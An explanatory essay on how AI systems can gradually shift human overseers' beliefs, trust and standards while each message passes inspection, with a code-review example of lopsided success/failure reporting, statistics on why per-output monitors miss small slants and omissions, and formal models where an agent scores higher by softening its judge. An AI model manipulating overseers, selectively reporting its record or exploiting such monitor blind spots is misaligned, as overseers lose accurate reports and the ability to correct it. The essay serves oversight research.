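# Cumulative influence on human overseers and the limits of monitoring AI outputs one at a time

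## How an overseer can change while every message passes inspection

Many organisations that use AI systems for serious work put a person in charge of the output. An engineer reads a code change before it goes into the product, or an analyst checks a report before it goes to a client. The overseer is the person whose approval, correction or permission an AI system works under. This arrangement relies on the overseer's judgement staying fairly steady while the quality of the system's work varies. But someone who works with the same system for weeks learns from it and gets used to it, and may approve work they would have rejected at the start.

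Drift is any gradual change in an overseer's beliefs, trust or standards, whatever its cause and whether or not it is warranted. Cumulative influence is drift that many interactions with an AI system produce together, although none of them looks objectionable alone. It may be intentional or unintentional.

### Approval as the target, and a monitor behind it

The word "overseer" has this sense in *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that proposes an alternative to AI systems with goals of their own. Christiano imagines a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An AI built this way is approval-directed, meaning that it is designed to do what its overseer would approve of. Because the ratings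 are hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many agents at once without scoring their actions, and the imagined Hugh can have hours of thought, assistants and the benefit of hindsight for every small decision.

A system could earn approval by manipulating the person who gives it. Steven Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes a proposed solution, following an earlier analysis by Abram Demski. If a system maximises the score a human will give in the future, manipulating the human is a good plan, because the manipulated human will give a high score. If the system instead scores each plan by what the human currently thinks of it, "brainwash the human" scores badly, because the human has not yet been brainwashed and dislikes the idea. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) had made a similar case, arguing that an AI does not need a very accurate model of people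 to predict that they object to manipulation.

No one can count on training to deliver this perfectly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, judge that most attempts to train away manipulative outputs have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations. So a developer may add a per-output monitor as a backstop. This is a person or program that scores each message or action separately and flags those above a threshold. It works well on a threat or a plain lie, where a single message contains the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes many safety controls as built around individual actions, and concludes that this "no longer suffices" for systems that run for days or weeks. OpenAI is concerned there with sequences of actions that lead to an outcome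 nobody would have approved, which is a different problem from a sequence of messages that changes the approver, and an easier one to see.

### Eight weeks of code review

In this invented example, an engineer reviews an AI agent's changes to a company's payment software. The agent submits 20 changes a week for eight weeks, 160 in all. Each week, one change in five later needs a repair, for a total of 32 failures.

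The agent sends a message with each batch of changes, reporting how the earlier changes turned out. When a change has worked, the agent writes a paragraph saying which tests passed, how much faster the checkout page loads, and which customer complaint the change resolves. When a change has failed, the agent writes one line saying that it has withdrawn Tuesday's change to the retry logic and attached a replacement. Every message is accurate and polite, so a monitor that checks each one separately for falsehood, flattery or pressure correctly finds none.

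The engineer has other work, so she takes in all the paragraphs but only about half of the single lines. By week eight she remembers 128 successes and 16 failures, and puts the failure rate at 11 per cent when it is 20. Suppose a full review takes her 20 minutes and catches every fault, and each fault she misses loses the company two hours. Skipping a review then loses 24 minutes on average, so reviewing is worth the time. But at the failure rate she believes, skipping would lose only about 13 minutes, so she starts to skim. In week one she sent back a change because it had no test for what happens when the bank's server doesn't respond. In week eight she approves a change with the same gap.

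The overseer reasons correctly from what she remembers, but what she remembers is a biased sample because the two kinds of message differ in length. No single message contains that difference, and a monitor won't flag a signal that stays below its threshold each time, however often the signal recurs.

The example is simplified, but reviewers do take shortcuts of this sort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research that found that experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. The research does not establish that an uneven record of successes and failures produced these shortcuts.

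### Beliefs, trust and standards

Any of three shifts in the engineer by week eight could explain why she approved the faulty change, and the remedy depends on which one occurred.

Her beliefs are what she thinks is true about the system and its work. Here the belief is a number, 11 per cent, and anyone with the repair log can show that it is wrong. An accurate tally at the end of each week would correct it.

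Trust is how far a reviewer relies on the system without checking. It shows in which files she opens and how long she reads them, and it can change while her beliefs about the system stay accurate. She might know that one change in five fails and still skim because checking is tedious. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If a reviewer skims to save effort, a tally of failures would do little, but a rule that she must open every file might do more.

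A standard is the quality or safety level at which an overseer approves a piece of work. To tell a lowered standard from misplaced trust, a colleague could point out the missing test and ask her about it. If she says she overlooked it and sends the change back, her standard is intact and she missed the fault because she trusted too much. If she says nobody really needs those tests, her standard has dropped, and neither the tally nor the rule about opening files will restore it.

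The three changes reinforce one another. An engineer who underestimates the failure rate sees skimming as sensible, and after months of skimming without a visible disaster, the old requirement seems too strict. By then the engineer may be unable to tell which change came first.

### Steering, side effect or learning

The same eight weeks of messages could also have come about in quite different ways.

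In the worst case, the system steers her deliberately, writing the uneven reports because they make her more lenient. Bengio and colleagues give a common definition of manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and this steering would meet it. It would fall outside some narrower definitions. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines deception as a model's capability to "deliberately and strategically misinform a user", which would not cover the example because every sentence in it is true.

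The uneven reports could equally be a side effect of training for approval. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters may prefer a full account of a success to a full account of a failure. Training would then make full accounts of success more common, even if the model has no representation of the engineer or her leniency. Bengio and colleagues warn that such training may reward models for manipulating users even if no developer wants this. It may also reward sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its users more than the facts support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that sycophantic models validate people more often than human judges of the same situations do, and that users nevertheless prefer and trust these models more. Training on those users' ratings would further reinforce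 the sycophancy.

The engineer may also have learned something true. If the failure rate in the example really did fall to 10 per cent by week eight, skipping a review would lose her 12 minutes on average, while doing one would take 20, so she would be right to skim. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described similar reasoning. They saw less value in further checking after repeated success, and they adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. The study distinguishes this from an indiscriminate habit of trusting machines, which seems fair. A monitor that flagged every change in an overseer would also flag justified changes like this one.

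Most real cases will mix earned and unearned trust. If the failure rate falls from 20 to 18 per cent while the engineer still misses half of the bad news, her own estimate ends up near 10. Only two points of that ten-point fall reflect a real improvement, and at 18 per cent she should still be doing full reviews. Working this out requires the repair log as well as the messages. Even together, these records are not enough to show whether the unearned part came from steering or from training, since both produce the same text. Researchers also dispute how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

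### Why approval-directed AI has more to lose

Drift in an overseer weakens oversight of any AI system. Suppose the agent in the example had a fixed goal, such as making the payment software run as fast as possible. A careless reviewer would let more of its bad changes through, but the goal would still be speed in week eight, and a new reviewer could check the software against that goal and the company's written requirements. *Corrigibility* discusses a separate, well-known problem with fixed-goal systems, which is that by default they have reason to resist changes to their goals.

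With an approval-directed AI the engineer's judgement is the goal. Write $R_t(a)$ for the rating that the overseer of week $t$ would give to action $a$ on reflection. The system then picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R_t(a)].$$

If $R_8$ differs from $R_1$, the system's behaviour changes too. An agent that correctly predicts that the engineer no longer cares about tests for a silent bank server will stop writing them. When she reviews the result, she scores it with $R_8$, so she doesn't count the missing tests as an error and her review doesn't correct the system.

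Christiano's *Approval directed agents* partly anticipates this problem. It says that approval-directed systems inherit stability or instability from their overseers, and counts it as an advantage that a system can improve as its overseer grows wiser. Christiano also considers an overseer, Hugh, who becomes apathetic and rates actions superficially. He argues that the agent would then behave lackadaisically, which is far better than working against its user, and that someone would notice quickly unless Hugh approved of hiding the mistake. Quick detection is plausible if Hugh lapses suddenly, but much less plausible if he lapses slowly, because he is the person best placed to notice and his sense of normal work shifts along with his ratings.

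Using a hypothetical rating helps somewhat. An engineer who thought about the week-eight change for three hours would stop skimming, and she might well count the failures in the log. Long reflection could correct her trust and beliefs, but it would do less for her standards, since she would reflect with the standards she now has. Christiano worried that very long reflection might alter a person's priorities, so he suggested asking what the overseer would say after "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions", but by week eight the engineer's normal conditions include the AI.

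The defence that Byrnes describes meets the same difficulty. It rejects a plan when the current human, looking at the plan, would object. In the code-review example there may be no objectionable plan to look at. The plan for Tuesday is to send one true line about a withdrawn change, and the engineer of week one would have approved that as readily as the engineer of week eight. The argument in *Corrigibility* likewise concerns an agent that considers an action "precisely because it is manipulative". Both arguments are fairly strong against deliberate steering. They are weak against a side effect of training, where manipulation is no part of the reason for the action. (*Corrigibility* does discuss gradual drift, but in the values of the AI as developers make it more capable.)

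One could permanently hold the system to the engineer's ratings from week one. That would block both the earned and unearned parts of the change, and it is far from clear that the engineer at their least experienced is the right baseline. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as a requirement to follow a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The main difficulty is deciding which influence is inappropriate, since an accurate progress report, for example, ought to influence the person who reads it.

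### Two questions for the evidence

An overseer could therefore drift while every message passes inspection. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the first thing to find out is whether small influences add up. Several writers expect them to. Gausen holds that influence accumulates and can increase over repeated exposure. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) conjectures that routine, often benign exchanges narrow the alternatives people consider and raise their confidence without any new information. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that repeated reassurance may weaken judgement "without a single clearly harmful event", though it offers this as a mechanism to investigate.

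There are also decent reasons to expect that small influences won't accumulate. People forget, and in the formal model of *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), reliance on an adviser grows with use and fades with disuse. If the effect of each small influence fades before the next one arrives, the engineer will have changed roughly as much after eight weeks as after one. She also has other sources of information, such as colleagues, customers and occasional outages, and Bengio and colleagues note that competing viewpoints could limit the effect of any one source. They also list the lack of long-term evidence among the main obstacles to judging how sustained use affects people.

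If the influences do add up, a monitor that checks one output at a time could not detect it. The trajectory-level monitoring that OpenAI adopted examines a whole run of the system's actions together, so it might detect the lopsided reports. But it would still examine the AI's side of the exchange, while the change is in the overseer. Gausen similarly argues that automated evaluations can detect persuasive arguments in a model's answers but do not measure how those arguments affect people.

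The overseer and the people around her may also miss the change. *Looks Fine to Me* reports that some participants' accounts indicated their oversight had slackened without their noticing at the time. An outside observer would not have found this easy to notice either, since no single behaviour consistently marked effective or ineffective oversight.

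## The statistics of judging messages one at a time

Suppose a monitor scores every message from an AI system for slant, meaning how much more favourable the message is to the system's work than the facts warrant. Even an honest system's messages are sometimes a little too cheerful or a little too gloomy, so their scores spread around an average. We set that average to 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, to 1, and assume the scores follow a normal distribution, written $N(0,1)$. A second system slants every message very slightly, and its scores on the same scale follow $N(0.2,1)$. Its messages are on average a fifth of a standard deviation too favourable, which is far too little to notice in any one of them.

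People have to investigate each flag, so the monitor can flag only a few messages. At a threshold of 2.33, it flags 1 per cent of the ordinary messages and about 1.7 per cent of the slanted ones. Over 400 messages, or ten each working day for eight weeks, the honest system would average 4 flags and the slanted system between 6 and 7, a difference too small to prompt an investigation.

### What adding up the scores gains

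Now add the scores instead. The total for 400 honest messages averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 20, because the spread of a sum of independent scores grows with the square root of their number. The total for 400 slanted messages averages 80. The two are 4 standard deviations apart:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 400}{\sqrt{400}} = 4.$$

If the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes 46.5, it wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest systems and catches about 95 per cent of slanted ones.

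Comparing 95 per cent with 1.7 per cent isn't quite fair, because one false-alarm rate is per message and the other is per stream of 400 messages. If every message had a 1 per cent chance of being falsely flagged, 98 per cent of honest streams would contain at least one false flag. The table therefore compares four rules that each falsely flag about 1 per cent of honest streams, or slightly fewer.

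| Rule for raising an alarm over 400 messages | Slanted streams caught |
|---|---|
| Any one message scores above 4.05 | 2% |
| Ten or more messages score above 2.33 | 14% |
| 224 or more messages score above 0 | 80% |
| The total passes 46.5 | 95% |

The rule that catches 80 per cent is very crude, recording only whether each message scored above or below the ordinary average, but it uses all 400 messages. A per-output monitor does badly mainly because it discards every score below its threshold, where almost all of the evidence is. If the slant is constant, no other test on these scores catches more than their total does at the same false-alarm rate.

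Adding up is slow, though. At the same false-alarm rate, a total catches only 18 per cent of slanted streams after one week and 50 messages, and 69 per cent after four weeks. The number of messages needed grows with the inverse square of the slant, so a slant of 0.2 takes about 400 messages to catch 95 per cent of the time, and a slant of 0.1 takes about 1,600.

The total also depends heavily on where the monitor's baseline is set. A total of 46.5 over 400 messages is an average of only 0.12 per message, so an honest system whose messages average 0.12 above the baseline will set off the alarm about half the time. The correct baseline can also change over time. *RAW* (2026), a study of how people react when deployed AI models refuse their requests, found that the refusal rate of one version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4 per cent in November 2023 to 25.4 per cent in March 2024, in a sample weighted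 towards risky requests. Refusals are not slant, but a monitor with a baseline fixed in November would have been badly wrong by March. The change disappeared once the study controlled for what people asked, so it would probably help to compare messages only with others about similar work.

### When one message resembles the next

The calculation so far treats the 400 scores as independent. Real messages usually aren't. A good week on a project produces a run of cheerful reports, and a system that has just praised a plan tends to go on praising it. The lag-one correlation measures how closely each score follows the one before, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose it is 0.6, and that the resemblance dies away geometrically as messages get further apart. The effective number of independent messages is then

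$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho} = 400 \times \frac{0.4}{1.6} = 100.$$

So 400 messages provide about as much evidence as 100 would otherwise. The separation between the honest and slanted totals falls from 4 standard deviations to 2, and the catch rate falls from 95 per cent to about 37. Getting back to 95 per cent would take roughly 1,600 messages, or 32 weeks at the same pace.

A monitor that ignored the correlation would instead give too many false alarms. The correlation raises the standard deviation of an honest stream's total from 20 to 40, so an alarm still set at 46.5 goes off for 12 per cent of honest systems. It also catches 80 per cent of slanted ones, so the monitor might seem to work well to anyone who hadn't checked its false alarms.

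In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for this mistake in research on real conversations. The data were 202 conversations between German-speaking users and four AI systems, with 11,639 pairs of turns. Schessl computed 66 measures for each pair, had an AI judge label which replies were manipulative, and checked which measures were associated with the labels. The lag-one correlation varied widely by type of measure. It was 0.057 for the distance in meaning between one turn and the next, which leaves the equivalent of 10,394 independent pairs, and 0.928 for running totals, which leaves about 435.

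Schessl then tested each association in two ways. The usual test counts every pair of turns as a separate observation. The corrected test uses the effective number of observations, and also redraws whole conversations at random 2,000 times to check that the association doesn't depend on a few of them. Of the 81 associations that passed the usual test, 47 also passed the corrected test and 34 (42 per cent) failed it.

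The correction seems to pick out sounder findings. In 50 conversations that Schessl had held back, 57 per cent of the associations that survived the correction appeared again, against 30 per cent of those it rejected. But 30 per cent is a lot for findings that are supposed to be spurious, so the correction may be too strict. The formula above suits an average or a total. For an association between a measure and a label, the loss depends on how persistent both of them are, and Schessl's version uses only the persistence of the measure. An association also has to pass both halves of the corrected test, so an overly strict formula in one half can cause it to be rejected even if it passes the other.

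The 42 per cent figure comes from five users writing in one language, and Schessl accepts that other collections of conversations may give higher or lower rates. The paper is stronger evidence that the error can be serious than that it usually is. The error is easy to make, and 26 of the 30 published papers that Schessl surveyed did not account for the dependence between turns.

Schessl recommends that researchers prefer changes from one turn to the next over running totals, because the changes are much less correlated. That makes sense for finding the turn at which something went wrong, but it would hide a steady slant. If every message has a slant of 0.2, subtracting each score from the next gives zero. Schessl does accept running totals for questions about a conversation as a whole, and cumulative influence is such a question.

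Messages can also resemble one another because they come from the same conversation or the same person. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) studies when people question an AI's answers in real conversations. It finds that requests for evidence and corrections cluster, mostly because conversations differ and partly because of the order of turns. The same user's conversations aren't independent either. In the largest sample in *RAW*, 92.9 per cent of 36,410 conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once, and treating them as independent overstates the precision of the results.

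This sort of dependence is worse for a monitor, because a longer record doesn't average it away. Suppose honest streams have their own long-run averages, perhaps because some projects go better than others, and that these averages have a standard deviation of 0.1. The separation after $n$ messages becomes

$$\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+0.01\,n}}.$$

At 400 messages this is 1.8, for a catch rate of 30 per cent, and it never exceeds 2, for a catch rate of 37 per cent, however large $n$ grows. Comparing a stream with its own past avoids this limit, but only if the slant began after the record began.

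### A pattern that no single message contains

For a total to reveal slant, each slanted message must also score a little high, which might not happen in the code-review example. A paragraph about a success and a single line about a failure are both ordinary messages. If each scores what an honest message would score, the average slant is 0, and the total stays at 0 whether there are 400 messages or 4,000. The total also doesn't reflect the order of messages. An agent could send its best news just before each request for approval, and the total would be the same as if it had sent that news afterwards.

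A monitor can still find such patterns if it measures a relation between messages. In the code-review example, it could group the reports by outcome and compare their lengths, and the difference would be clear after a few failures. A longer record then helps as before, but only if someone has thought to measure the right relation.

Online fraud detection offers some practical evidence. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a system with one detector for single messages and another for whole conversations. Of its 126 correct detections, 94 came from reasoning about the conversation. The system keeps a running summary of earlier evidence because a scammer may claim an identity early and exploit it much later, when the recent messages look harmless on their own. A monitor that kept only the latest few messages would lose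 the earlier evidence. Scams are easier to detect than an overseer's gradual drift, though, because the combined evidence points to a crime.

Selection is harder to detect, because the evidence of it is in the messages that nobody sent. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled how the tobacco industry influenced policy on smoking. In the model, scientists test which of two actions works better, and by chance some of their honest results favour the worse one. A propagandist passes only those results to policy makers, who update rationally on everything they receive. Every result is genuine, so someone who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain that the worse action was better. The model exaggerates the effect somewhat,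 since policy makers can receive the same result from a scientist and from the propagandist and count it twice. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead, which is mildly encouraging for overseers who have other sources of information.

This kind of selection doesn't require anyone to want a particular outcome. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user unsure about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion and the chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a "factual sycophant" reports whichever true fact best supports the opinion she just voiced. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted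 how often the user became 99 per cent confident of the falsehood. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts made this rarer but did not prevent it. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not prevent it either.

Their settings let us calculate how long a monitor would need to detect a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose that vaccines are safe and that the user says in every round that they are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would give her an alarming fact 40 per cent of the time. A chatbot that is always sycophantic would give her one whenever either of its two facts is alarming, which is 64 per cent of the time. A monitor given the 40 per cent figure would need about 65 rounds to catch the sycophantic chatbot 95 per cent of the time with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The user would go from undecided to 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous in only about 40 rounds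 on average, so she would often be convinced before the monitor caught the chatbot.

A monitor that did not know whether vaccines are safe would do far worse. If vaccines were dangerous, an impartial chatbot would report alarming facts 60 per cent of the time, which is so close to 64 per cent that telling the two rates apart would take about 2,300 rounds. With other settings the rates could match exactly, and then no number of rounds would be enough.

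The same thing could happen in the code review. If the agent left out half of its 32 failures, it would report 128 successes and 16 failures. An honest agent with a failure rate of 11 per cent could have sent exactly the same messages. However many messages there were, a reviewer would need the repair log to tell the two agents apart, which would then take an afternoon. A longer record therefore helps with order and uneven emphasis, where both sides of the comparison are in the text. It helps with omission only alongside a separate record of what happened.

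An experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, shows how little selection it takes to mislead people. They asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm guesses might offer 8-10-12. That example fits the real rule, and a chatbot choosing at random could also have offered it. With the confirming chatbot, 8.4 per cent of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples and 5.9 per cent of those who used an ordinary chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose.

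The comparison between random examples and the ordinary chatbot was exploratory, and the task took about five minutes. The results don't show how professionals behave over weeks. But every example in the confirming condition would have passed an accuracy check.

### When only the overseer changes

Two engineers could receive the same 400 messages, all accurate and evenly written, and one might keep opening every file while the other gets bored and stops. Anything a monitor computes from the messages is the same for both engineers, so it can't flag one without flagging the other. More generally, if the messages have the same distribution whether or not the overseer drifts, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will catch drift 1 per cent of the time, however many messages it examines.

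Cases like this may well be common. Repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile to participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, and an overseer can learn of similar success through entirely honest reports.

The limit applies to the AI's side of the exchange. An overseer also leaves traces, such as how often she asks for evidence, how long she takes to approve a change and how many she sends back. A slow fall in any of these is a weak signal that adding up many observations can detect, with the same complications from correlation. The finding in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* is a reason for caution, because if scrutiny varies mostly between conversations, a month with less scrutiny may only mean that the work was different. A record that the engineer checks less also won't show whether she is wrong to, because that depends on how good the work was.

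Watching overseers as a group may not help either. Batista and Griffiths consider ideally rational users whose chatbot picks examples to fit whatever hypothesis they have just stated. They prove that average belief in each hypothesis across many such users stays exactly the same, but each user grows more confident in her own hypothesis, right or wrong. A survey that reported only the average would therefore miss the drift, so a check has to follow individuals.

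### Influence that fades

Everything above concerns whether a monitor could detect a steady push. Whether the push does much to the overseer is a separate question, because people forget. A simple model treats each week's messages as one push of size $a$, and supposes that a fraction $r$ of the overseer's existing shift survives from one week to the next. Her total shift after week $t$ is then

$$x(t) = r\,x(t-1) + a.$$

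The shift grows until the amount she forgets each week, $(1-r)x$, equals the new push. It therefore levels off at $a/(1-r)$.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. Using 40 per cent and treating a month as four weeks gives a rough value of $r = 0.4^{1/4} \approx 0.8$, which puts the ceiling at about five times one push. The overseer would be 84 per cent of the way to that ceiling by week eight. Faster fading would lower the ceiling, to about three pushes if only 20 per cent of a push remained after four weeks.

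An error that has a ceiling can still grow large enough to change a decision. In the code-review example, skipping reviews seems worthwhile to the engineer once she believes the failure rate is below 16.7 per cent, 3.3 points under the true figure. If each week's messages lower her estimate by one point, she passes that mark in the sixth week. If they lower it by 0.6 of a point, her error levels off at 2.9 points and she never reaches it. If pushes of the same size came daily instead of weekly, the error would level off at about 31 times the size of one push.

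The model assumes that every push is the same size, that all pushes fade at the same constant rate, and that they simply add up. Each assumption could be wrong. Memory may well fade quickly at first and then hardly at all. Suppose 60 per cent of each push vanishes within a week and the other 40 per cent is permanent. A researcher who measured retention after a month would get the same 40 per cent, but the total shift would grow without limit. After eight weeks it would be 3.8 pushes, against 4.1 in the model with steady fading, so an experiment of that length would barely distinguish them. After a year it would be about 21 pushes, against 5.

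Pushes might also affect one another. People may get used to a system's optimism and discount it, which would weaken later pushes. Or an overseer who already trusts the system may accept its next report more readily. If each accumulated push strengthens the next by a tenth of a push, the ceiling doubles from five pushes to ten. If it strengthens the next by a fifth, the strengthening cancels the forgetting and there is no ceiling. So a fairly modest feedback of this kind would matter more than the exact rate of forgetting.

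A longitudinal check compares the same overseer, or the same stream of interactions, at several points in time. Even with steady fading, its result depends on when the tests take place. In the model, the shift is 4.6 pushes by week 12 and 4.8 by week 16. Someone who tested the overseer only in those two weeks would find almost no change and might call her judgement stable, although nearly all of the shift happened before the first test.

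## Formal models of a judge whose standards the AI can change

Most methods for training AI systems on human ratings assume that the rater's standards are fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, the system's actions can change how the person rates its work, so it can raise its score either by doing better work or by changing the judge. One can then calculate when changing the judge would lead to a higher score, but it is much harder to say which version of the judge should count.

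### A strict overseer who can become lenient

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts in steps. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and a single rule for scoring each step. A Dynamic Reward MDP has a family of scoring rules instead:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

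- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations the outside world can be in, such as the current version of the payment software. The situation at step $t$ is $s_t$.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and $\theta_t$ is the person's state at step $t$. It includes anything in the person that affects their ratings, so it covers beliefs, trust and standards together.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the AI, and $a_t$ is the action it takes at step $t$.
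- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action. The AI's influence on the person enters the model here.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and ending up in $s_{t+1}$.

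A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its horizon, $H$, is the number of steps it plans for. We can use any $\theta$ to score any step, including one that happened while the person was in a different cognitive state.

In a simple example, the overseer is either strict or lenient, so $\Theta$ has two members. A strict overseer approves 60 per cent of the outputs the system submits, and a lenient one approves 90 per cent. At each step, the system either submits an output or softens the overseer, which gives her nothing to approve at that step but makes her lenient from then on. She starts strict, and the system has ten steps. The table gives the expected number of approvals.

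| Who judges the outputs | Ten outputs, no softening | One step of softening, nine outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer as she is at each step | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| A strict overseer throughout | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| A lenient overseer throughout | 9.0 | 8.1 |

Softening raises the count from 6 to 8.1, although it produces one fewer output and the outputs are no better. It is a loss under both fixed standards and scores higher in the top row only because the judge changes after the first step. Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case in which the person prefers not to be influenced in either cognitive state, yet a system that adds up their current ratings still influences them at every step except the last.

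### Planning for ten steps or for one

Whether softening pays depends on how far ahead the system plans. It costs one output at the strict rate and gains 0.3 approvals on each later output, so it pays when

$$0.9(H-1) > 0.6H,$$

which means a horizon longer than three steps. If the overseer's leniency wears off, it has to last for more than two outputs to be worth the step. So an overseer who recovers her old standard fairly quickly could still be worth softening, again and again.

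Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back from the second state to the first. If the system can get a higher long-run average rating from the person in the second state than in the first, every optimal policy with a long enough horizon moves the person to the second.

A myopic system, which maximises only the next approval, always submits an output, because submitting has an expected value of 0.6 and softening the overseer has an expected value of 0. Christiano's approval-directed agent chooses in roughly this way. But a myopic system can still change the overseer by accident. Suppose attaching a cheerful summary raises a strict overseer's approval rate from 60 to 62 per cent, and a few dozen such summaries make her lenient. The system will attach one every time to gain the two percentage points, and will eventually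 make her lenient.

Simulations of recommender systems show both effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) modelled users whose tastes shift in response to what a recommender shows them. A recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and a myopic one did so less. On the study's measure of unwanted shifts, the long-run recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender penalised for shifting users' tastes. Because the users were simulated, the results show that such shifts can happen but are weak evidence of how large they are on real platforms.

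A shorter horizon isn't always safer, either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Similarly, an overseer who discovers that cheerful summaries hid a serious fault might become far stricter, and only a system with a long horizon would account for that.

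It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict how many of the next ten outputs the overseer will approve after each possible action. The system takes the action with the highest prediction, and the developer retrains the model on the results. The system never plans beyond its next action, but the prediction includes the extra approvals gained by softening the overseer. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this procedure leads to the long-horizon optimum if the predictions are accurate enough. They describe YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose videos by predicted watch time over a whole session, as a system of this type. So a developer who wants a myopic system has to check what period its metrics cover, since a metric such as monthly approval rate or contract renewal has a long horizon built in.

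### Eight ways of choosing the judge

If the person's ratings can change, a designer has to decide which ratings the system should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The third column of the table shows each answer applied to the ten-step case, assuming that the overseer would have stayed strict without the system.

| Objective | Standard that scores each step | Softens the overseer? | Main weakness |
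|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at that step | Yes | Rewards influence over long horizons |
| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Yes | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | No | Can lock in a bad standard |
| Natural shifts reward | The standard they would have had without the AI | No | Gives no credit for improving on that standard |
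| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at that step, but the AI may not alter how standards develop | No | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The standard now, for the next step only | No | Still allows accidental influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designer considers correct | No, with either standard | Someone has to pick the standard |
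| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | No | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. Under it, the system could make the overseer more lenient at the last step and still score 8.1, because she would then judge all nine outputs by her new standards. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on human feedback resembles this objective, since raters judge a response after it has influenced them. The same training resembles myopic reward if a whole response counts as a single step. Both comparisons rest on idealised assumptions about how developers collect the ratings.

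ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, requires the system to be at least as good as no system by every standard the person could come to hold. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it selects one that none of the others improves on. ParetoUD allows some influence. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that either choice is better than staying stuck, so the system may encourage one of them.

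Under six of the eight objectives, the system does not soften the strict overseer, but hers is an easy case because softening counts as a loss by both fixed standards. The objectives do worse when the person's possible selves disagree. In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates this at −100 now but would rate it at +100 if he came to believe them. Under real-time reward, the system converts him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Under initial reward, it does not convert him if he starts out as a sceptic. If he already believes the theories when the developer records his preferences, it keeps him a believer and would convert him again if he ever changed his mind. ParetoUD permits only inaction, because either the sceptical Bob or the believing Bob would object to anything else.

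A fixed standard can even give the system an incentive to change the person. In another example, Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves this initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy, for as long as it runs.

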